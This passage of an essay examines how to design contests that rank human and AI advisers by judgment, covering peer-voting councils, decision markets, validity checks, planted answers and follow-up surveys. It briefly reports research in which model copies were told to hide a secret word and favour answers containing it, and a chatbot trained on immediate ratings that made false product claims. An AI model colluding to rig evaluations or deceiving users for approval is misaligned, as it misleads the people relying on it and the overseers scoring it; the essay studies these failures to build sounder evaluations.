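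The best evidence against assuming that the best adviser deserves the most votes comes from *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024). In this contest, 20 models with equal votes wrote 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts, answered all of them and judged one another's answers. A model's success at answering was almost unrelated to its quality as a judge, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.08. Mistral Large, for example, came 15th for its answers but was the best at clearly separating the other models. The study measured judging by things like consistency and agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show which judges were right.

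The Council's ranking of nine models correlated more strongly with a ranking by 102 online participants (0.72) than Chatbot Arena's did (0.33). The participants were members of the public choosing between answers to other people's dilemmas, so the correlation is evidence that AI judges can predict popularity.

### When mutual regard drifts from the truth

Weighting can make favouritism worse. Suppose three of six advisers flatter their clients and three are frank. The flatterers give 90% of their approval to one another. The frank advisers are more open-minded and give 30% of theirs to the flatterers. With equal votes, the flatterers would receive 60% of all approval. With weighted votes, their share x has to satisfy

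x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)

so x is 75%. The flatterers gain influence because they are less generous to outsiders than the frank advisers are.

Chang and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this by telling some copies of a model to include a secret word in their answers and to favour any answer that contained it. These copies' scores rose quickly as the researchers added more of them alongside three ordinary competitors. The copies didn't always obey, and the researchers expect that copies given a more forceful instruction would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

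Favouritism can be unintentional. In Zhao and colleagues' Language Model Council, 12 of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the others rated them, although removing their ratings of themselves hardly changed the order. Qwen1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, perhaps because the researchers compared every answer with one by a smaller Qwen model. The bottom four models all averaged fewer than 200 words per answer, though the suggested limit was 250. If every judge prefers longer answers, reweighting their votes won't remove that bias.

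Chang and colleagues also describe a way to give outsiders a fixed share of the votes, regardless of how the competitors rate them. In the example with the flatterers, if a human panel holds 20% of the votes and gives the flatterers a fifth of its approval, the flatterers' share falls from 75% to about 54%. This limits how far the competitors can drift together, but the organiser has to choose the panel, which raises the same difficulties as choosing experts.

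### Decision markets

A decision market collects forecasts of what would happen under each option before anyone chooses. A village council deciding whether to keep its school or merge it with a neighbour's could ask how likely it is, under each option, that most parents will be satisfied in three years. Forecasters revise the public forecasts in turn, and the council takes the option with the higher final probability. Three years later it surveys the parents and pays each forecaster according to how much they improved the Brier score for the chosen option. It cancels all payments for the other option, since nobody can know how that would have turned out.

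The cancelled payments can give a forecaster a reason to mislead the council. Suppose the public forecasts are 68% for keeping the school and 20% for merging it, and the last forecaster believes the correct probabilities are 70% and 60%. Someone who moves a forecast from q to their true belief p expects to improve the Brier score by (p − q)².

| Forecast for keeping | Forecast for merging | Council's choice | Forecaster's expected gain |
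|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 60% (honest) | Keep | (0.70 − 0.68)² = 0.0004 |
| 50% (dishonest) | 60% (honest) | Merge | (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.16 |

The forecaster expects to gain 400 times as much by understating the better option as by forecasting honestly. The council uses a proper scoring rule, but the rule rewards honesty only if the forecasts don't influence which of them the council scores.

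The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues found a fix in which the council chooses by lottery, giving every option some chance, and divides the payment by the probability of the chosen option. Suppose the council gives the option with the better forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. An honest forecaster then expects 0.1 × (0.16 / 0.1) = 0.16 from the forecast for merging and 0.9 × (0.0004 / 0.9) = 0.0004 from the forecast for keeping. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster no longer gains by influencing the choice. Reporting 50% for keeping the school would now reduce the expected total from 0.1604 to 0.1204, because it makes that forecast worse.

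The drawback is that the council must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. If the better option is 10 percentage points more likely to satisfy parents, a 10% chance of choosing the other one lowers the overall chance of satisfying them by one percentage point. The council could reduce that 10% chance to 1%, but would then have to multiply payments on the less favoured option by 100, and a forecaster could owe a huge sum because of one unlucky result. The council must also follow the result of the draw. If forecasters suspect that it will ignore an unwelcome result, they again have a reason to mislead it. A company testing two versions of a website can accept these terms, but few people would accept them when deciding whether to emigrate.

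Drawing lots also solves a problem that would arise even if every forecaster were honest. In their paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues point out that governments may be more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* presents this as an argument against conditional prediction markets. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that requiring masks reduces deaths by 10% in either case.

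| Epidemic | Deaths without the rule | Deaths with the rule | Chance of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400,000 | 360,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 200,000 | 180,000 | 20% |

An honest forecaster should predict 324,000 deaths if the government requires masks and 240,000 if it doesn't, because a mandate suggests a more severe epidemic. Anyone who read the difference as the effect of masks would wrongly conclude that they kill 84,000 people. If the government chose at random, its choice would not depend on how severe the epidemic was, and the difference between the forecasts would show the real benefit of masks.

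Even honest forecasts are of little use if the council asks the wrong question. If it asked only how much money each option would save, forecasters would have just as much reason to be honest, but the council might close the school based on savings alone.

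## Contest designs for open-ended decisions

A contest between advisers will produce a ranking even if it measures the wrong thing, however well the organiser chooses the judges and the scoring rule. The organiser therefore needs to check whether the winners have better judgment or are just more persuasive. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of honesty, leadership and intelligence, and have had a standard check for it since 1959.

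### The multitrait-multimethod test

Any score reflects both the quality it is meant to measure and the method of measurement, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In an early study they cite, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, far more than the qualities themselves plausibly do. The raters had probably formed an overall impression of each teacher and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect.

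Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. In a contest between advisers, the qualities could be judgment and persuasiveness. One method could be a panel that scores the answers for soundness and for how convincing they are. The other could be a client survey that records how much each answer changed their opinion when they read it and, six months later, how good they think the advice was. The table gives invented results for two contests.

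| Correlation across advisers | Contest that passes | Contest that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment (panel) and judgment (clients) | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Persuasiveness (panel) and persuasiveness (clients) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Judgment (panel) and persuasiveness (panel) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Judgment (clients) and persuasiveness (clients) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Judgment (panel) and persuasiveness (clients) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
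| Judgment (clients) and persuasiveness (panel) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

For the contest to pass, the correlation between the two judgment scores has to be:

1. clearly above zero
2. higher than the correlations between judgment by one method and persuasiveness by the other
3. higher than the correlations between judgment and persuasiveness by the same method.

Campbell and Fiske also require the qualities to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. This test is informative only with three or more qualities. They concede that most tests of individual differences probably fail the third requirement.

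In the failing contest, the panel's judgment score predicts how much an adviser sways clients (0.40) better than it predicts what clients think of the advice six months later (0.25). The 0.75 suggests a halo effect, in which panel members call an answer sound because they found it convincing.

People could mistake general mental ability for judgment, as they could persuasiveness. In the 1930s, a psychologist examined a test of "social intelligence" with parts on remembering faces, recognising people's moods and seeing jokes. These three parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no sign that the test measured a separate social ability. A contest of judgment could fail in the same way, so the organiser should also measure general ability.

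The two methods also have to differ substantially. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 53 language models 56 standard tests and compared the resulting rankings. For a subset of tests, they estimated that sharing a scoring format increased agreement between rankings about twice as much as sharing a subject did. When they classified formats only by whether the test used an AI judge, sharing a subject no longer increased agreement. Two contests that both use AI judges may therefore agree because of the judges, and two contests with similar expert panels would have the same problem.

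Two measures of what seems to be the same quality can give very different results. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than human advice. When they said how much the advice had changed their minds, the gap was only 0.27, and the amounts they donated hardly differed. An organiser who asked only which adviser was more convincing would have greatly overestimated the AI's influence.

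### Rewriting answers in a neutral style

Statistical corrections for style account only for features someone has measured. An organiser can instead have an editor or a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain prose, at a similar length, and show judges only the rewritten versions.

Putting all answers in a single style should help most with AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers that had the same content but were written either with headings and lists or in ordinary prose. On 30 pairs, two human readers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so they had no clear shared preference. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a measure of this bias fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for one small model after another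 model rewrote all the answers in one style. The remaining bias may have come from the content.

Rewriting can't help judges who don't understand the reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 solutions by real students that an AI judge had seriously misgraded, using a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still seriously misgraded 64 of them.

The rewriter may also change more than the style. When Kumar and colleagues asked a language model to improve Reddit comments with small edits, it nearly tripled their length. In *RATE*, a study of the models that predict human preferences during AI training, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a partial solution, which is to compare two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Suppose warmth raises a panel's score by 1 point and spelling mistakes lower it by half a point. A warm answer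 with mistakes gets 7. A language model rewrites it in a neutral tone but also corrects the spelling, so the rewrite gets 6.5 and warmth appears to add only half a point. If the model then rewrites the neutral version in a warm tone, the result gets 7.5. The two rewrites differ by the correct 1 point because both have correct spelling.

This method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the panel's judgments equally in warm and neutral answers. An organiser could use it to find out how much style sways a panel before paying for neutral versions of every answer.

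Rewriting answers in neutral language also hides the adviser's tact, which clients may need. For example, it is useful to be able to tell a man kindly that he is wrong about his son. It seems best to have the panel judge the neutral versions for soundness and let clients read the originals.

### Judges who are not the client

Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering advisers highly and are more willing to use them again, so the person who asked for advice should not be its only judge. An outsider has less reason to want flattery and may also think more clearly about the problem.

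There is modest evidence that people think more clearly about other people's conflicts than about their own. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies and found that people reasoned more wisely about others' conflicts by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person thinking about someone else's conflict would outscore a random person thinking about their own about 59% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because the effect was 0.22 in samples of more than 100 people and 0.48 in smaller ones. The researchers also did not check whether studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* suggests that the gap may depend on how sharply a culture separates a person's own concerns from those of people close to them. Lin and colleagues found a smaller effect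 in Eastern samples (0.26) than in Western ones (0.40), but the difference could be due to chance.

Outsiders don't know the client, however. A stranger may approve of advice to take a better-paid job abroad without knowing that the client has promised to look after their father. Clients can reduce this problem by listing what matters most to them before they see any advice, so that outsiders can judge the advice against that list.

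### Planting bad answers

An organiser can test the judges by mixing deliberately bad answers with the real ones. One bad answer might praise the client and endorse whatever they already wanted to do. Another might discuss every consideration under neat headings without making a recommendation. If a panel often ranks such answers above competent ones, its other verdicts deserve less trust.

Experiments with AI judges suggest this is a useful test. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) paired a short, good answer with a worse one that was short, long, or long and formatted. The judges were generally less likely to choose correctly when the worse answer was longer or better formatted, especially in general conversation and on safety questions. In 2024, another paper called *Judging the Judges* had AI judges mark a fake exam candidate who answered "Yes" or "Sure" to every question. Llama-2 70B, an old model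 from Meta, accepted many of these answers, a fault that didn't show in its marks for ordinary answers, which had agreed fairly well with people's.

Judges may learn to recognise crude planted answers and still fall for subtle flattery, so the organiser needs to plant answers of varying quality. Their bad advice could also harm a client who believes it, so the organiser should identify the planted answers as soon as the client has voted, or show them only to the panel.

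### Asking again months later

In an experiment reported in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shoppers gave two chatbots almost the same rating until they found out what they had bought. One chatbot was trained on ratings of the conversation alone, the other on ratings that took simulated consequences into account. Each of the 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask one of the chatbots about products before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated their chatbot right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

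| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

An arena would probably have recorded a tie between the chatbots. Their later ratings differed because training on immediate ratings had encouraged false claims about what products could do.

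A missing feature is much easier to notice than a bad career decision. After six months, clients may also defend their choice or blame the adviser for bad luck.

Many people will not reply to follow-up surveys. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin, then followed up on their decisions. The study recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about whether to quit a job. It collected 13,935 surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. Among people who had named a friend or relative to report on the outcome, 77% completed at least one survey themselves, compared with 58% of the others. A contest organiser could also ask participants to name someone, which would provide a second account of what happened.

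Levitt's results also suggest waiting longer than two months to measure outcomes. People assigned by coin toss to make an important change were happier on average than people assigned to change nothing, and the effect was clearest after six months.

A contest could flip a coin to decide which of two advisers' recommendations a client should follow, so that differences between the advisers' clients wouldn't distort the comparison. But when people flipped a coin for important decisions, they mostly ignored it. About 56% followed the result, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the flip changed the decisions of only about 12%. With so few people influenced by the flip, measuring the effect of a choice takes roughly 70 times as many people as it would if everyone followed it.

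### Recording reasons and forecasts

Advisers can make later verdicts fairer by recording their reasons and some forecasts before anyone knows the result. Suppose an adviser tells a teacher to resign and forecasts a 70% chance that the teacher will find work within three months. If the teacher is still unemployed after six months, the organiser can check how often the adviser's other 70% forecasts came true before calling this one a mistake. The record may also show that an adviser whose client did well had misunderstood the case.

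Written reasons are easier to fake than forecasts, so they are most useful when they contain something checkable, such as a claim about pension rules or a statement of what would change the recommendation.

### Cases with a hidden truth

An organiser who invents the case and keeps the answer secret doesn't have to wait six months to learn the outcome. *Tribunal*, a game from the AI company Softmax, does this with AI players. A prosecutor and a defender argue a criminal case before three jurors. The computer flips a coin to decide whether the accused is guilty, then creates twelve evidence cards that together point slightly towards the truth. One advocate gets seven cards and the other five, and each often holds evidence against its own side. Jurors see only the cards the advocates choose to show, but they know how many each is holding back, so a juror might become suspicious of a prosecutor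 who has seven cards and shows only two.

Jurors gain a point for a verdict that matches the hidden truth and lose one for a verdict that doesn't. An advocate who wins v of the three votes scores

(2v − 3) / 3

which is 1 point for a unanimous win, a third of a point for two votes, and the corresponding losses for one vote or none. The advocates don't know the truth either, so their scores reward persuasion alone.

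Because the computer assigns roles at random, Tribunal measures persuasiveness and truth-finding in the same players, but its public table gives each player only one overall rating. Rating each player separately as an advocate and as a juror would show whether the two skills are correlated, and would supply half of a multitrait-multimethod test. After 443 rounds, the seven players in the table were within about 23 points of one another. If the scale works like the one in chess, the best would beat the worst only about 53% of the time, so the players' ratings differ little so far.

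What a game measures depends on its scoring more than its format. *Among Them* (2025) has AI players look for hidden culprits to assess how well they persuade one another. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the wolves among them, and examines individual decisions as well as who won. Examining decisions is fairer to a villager who reasoned well but lost because the others chose badly.

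We learn much less about judgment from a simulated trial if its organizers don't know what really happened. In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina and unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery. The trial was based on a real case in which the judge had found the defendant guilty, according to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025). The acquittal may have reflected a reasonable doubt that the judge missed, or it may have been too lenient, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

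Some recent proposals for reasoning contests would combine several events, such as estimation, negotiation, codebreaking and searching for information. Others would let competitors write one another's questions and reward questions that separate strong players from weak ones. Mixing events makes it harder to win through a single trick, but the organiser has to decide how much each event counts. Competitors who write questions may score better by confusing their opponents than by testing them, especially if nobody checks the answers.

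Organisers can run thousands of simulated cases in a day, so they can collect enough results to compare similar players. But the rules always fix the goal, so a juror in Tribunal never has to decide whether finding the culprit matters more than protecting a frightened witness.

### Does skill in games carry over?

The best reason to trust simulated cases would be evidence that people who do well in them also decide well elsewhere. Business schools have looked for such evidence because many of their students run imaginary companies. *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) followed students for five years and found that those who did better in the game tended to do better on several measures of career success. Another follow-up found no relationship between a team's result and its members' later careers, perhaps because a team's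 result is a poor measure of any one member's performance.

*Peer Group Indicators Of The External Validity Of Business Games* looked at individuals within teams. Players whose teammates credited them with influence, leadership and value to the team later reported higher incomes or larger salary increases, and more promotions. The paper concluded that business games are valid. But people who impress their teammates in a classroom will probably impress their bosses too, so the result could mostly reflect popularity or persuasiveness rather than judgment.

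Careers are a poor test of judgment because promotion depends on ambition, connections and luck. A better study would compare scores in the game with the quality of later decisions, as rated by other people who didn't know the scores. Until someone does this, a good record in simulated cases is a reason to try an adviser on real ones.

### A contest with 12 advisers and 200 decisions

Suppose an organiser recruits 12 advisers, some human and some AI, and 200 people facing a real decision, such as whether to change careers or have an elderly parent move in. The contest ranks the advisers by a panel's scores for soundness, and the rest of the design tests that ranking.

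1. Before seeing any advice, each client describes the decision, lists what matters most to them and names a friend who can report on the outcome.
2. All 12 advisers answer every case, giving a recommendation, their reasons, and probabilities for three checkable events under each option.
3. Each client reads answers by four randomly chosen advisers, without names or probabilities. After each answer they mark which option they favour and how strongly, and at the end they rank the four.
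4. Three panel members from different backgrounds score neutral versions of these 800 answers for soundness, using the client's list. Three other people score the originals for how convincing they are.
5. Six months later, each client reads the same four answers again and ranks them by how good the advice was.
6. The organiser scores the probabilities for the option the client took, counting only the eight advisers whose answers the client didn't read.

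The last rule prevents an adviser from steering a client towards an option that is easy to predict, a problem that also affects decision markets. In half the cases, the organiser plants a flattering or empty fifth answer, which clients learn about right after ranking them all. The planted answers don't count in the advisers' rankings.

If 150 clients can be reached after six months, the contest produces the following data.

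| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Data for each adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' first ranking | Popularity | 67 clients |
| Change in clients' opinions | Persuasiveness | 67 clients |
| Panel's score for the original version | Persuasiveness | 67 answers |
| Panel's score for the neutral version | Judgment | 67 answers |
| Clients' ranking after six months | Judgment | 50 clients |
| Forecasts | Accuracy | 300 forecasts |

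If each of the three people scoring soundness spent five minutes on each of the 800 real answers, they would need about 200 hours in total. A human adviser who spent half an hour on each case would need 100 hours.

Twelve advisers are too few for the multitrait-multimethod test in its usual form. A correlation of 0.60 across 12 advisers has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.87, which includes the 0.25 of the failing contest. Even with 50 advisers, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75. Noise in the scores lowers correlations too. If the panel's scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the later rankings 0.6, their correlation would be about 0.69 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.6) even if both measured the same quality. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends correcting for this, but a correction can't make up for having so few advisers.

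The organiser can learn more by comparing answers within each case, especially when the panel and the client disagreed. Suppose the panel's favourite differs from the client's first choice for 90 of the 150 clients. Six months later, the organiser checks which of the two answers each of those 90 clients ranks higher.

- If 55 or more of the 90 now prefer the panel's favourite, the panel probably recognised something that clients appreciated only later. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time.
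- If 35 or fewer do, the panel's scores don't match what clients value even on reflection, or clients are defending their first choice.
- Anything in between leaves the question open.

If the true share is 65%, the organiser has about an 80% chance of seeing 55 or more. I would not accept that result alone as proof that the contest tracks judgment, because judgments made in hindsight have their own biases. The evidence would be much stronger if the panel's favourite advisers also made better forecasts and the panel rarely fell for planted answers.

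The contest would fail, leaving the organiser with an expensive ranking of what panels like, if the panel's soundness scores matched the convincingness ratings more closely than they matched the clients' later rankings. It would also fail if the panel often put flattering entries planted in the contest near the top, or if clients mostly stood by their first choices and their friends' reports gave no reason to think those choices were mistaken.

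Success would still leave the order of the advisers uncertain. If each adviser has 50 clients, an adviser's share of wins in the later rankings has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The data could distinguish a very good adviser from a poor one, but probably not the third-best from the fourth.

### Can anyone rank practical wisdom?

Someone might still object that practical wisdom is the wrong kind of thing to rank, partly because it concerns particular situations. A retired nurse may give excellent advice about caring for a dying parent and poor advice about selling a business, and the average of the two scores would not help either client decide whom to ask.

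An organiser can partly test this objection, for example by making half of the 200 decisions about work and half about family, then comparing how advisers do on each. If advisers who do well on work decisions do no better than others on family decisions, a single ranking is misleading. Separate rankings would then be better, although each would have only half as much data. If the same advisers do well on both, the objection is weaker.

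The other reason is that people disagree about what wisdom is. One adviser may tell a struggling musician to take an office job, while another says to keep playing for two more years. People who value security and people who value a vocation may rank these advisers in opposite orders without either group being mistaken. Desai and colleagues raise a similar possibility about AI safety tests, whose rankings often agree only weakly even when the tests are meant to measure the same thing. The tests may be bad, or the concept may have several parts that are only weakly related.

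I think this objection is right that a contest can't precisely rank good advisers, but a contest can still rule out bad ones. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition, such as pulse and breathing, that don't necessarily rise and fall together. A midwife can use a low score to spot a baby in trouble without believing that babies who score 9 and 10 differ in a single quality called health.

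Screening advisers takes less data than ranking them. Suppose the panel finds a serious fault in 20% of one adviser's answers and 5% of another's. With 67 answers each, that is about 13 faulty answers against 3, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the rates were 5% and 3%, 67 answers each would be too few to distinguish the advisers, and the organizers shouldn't claim a difference between them.

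Judges can also be wrong about what counts as a serious fault, as physicians who believed in bleeding would have been. To make this less likely, the organiser could require judges to name a specific fault, such as an invented fact, an ignored danger or a failure to ask about the client's children, and let the adviser respond. Unusual advice would not count as a fault. The musician could then choose among the remaining advisers by weighing security against playing.
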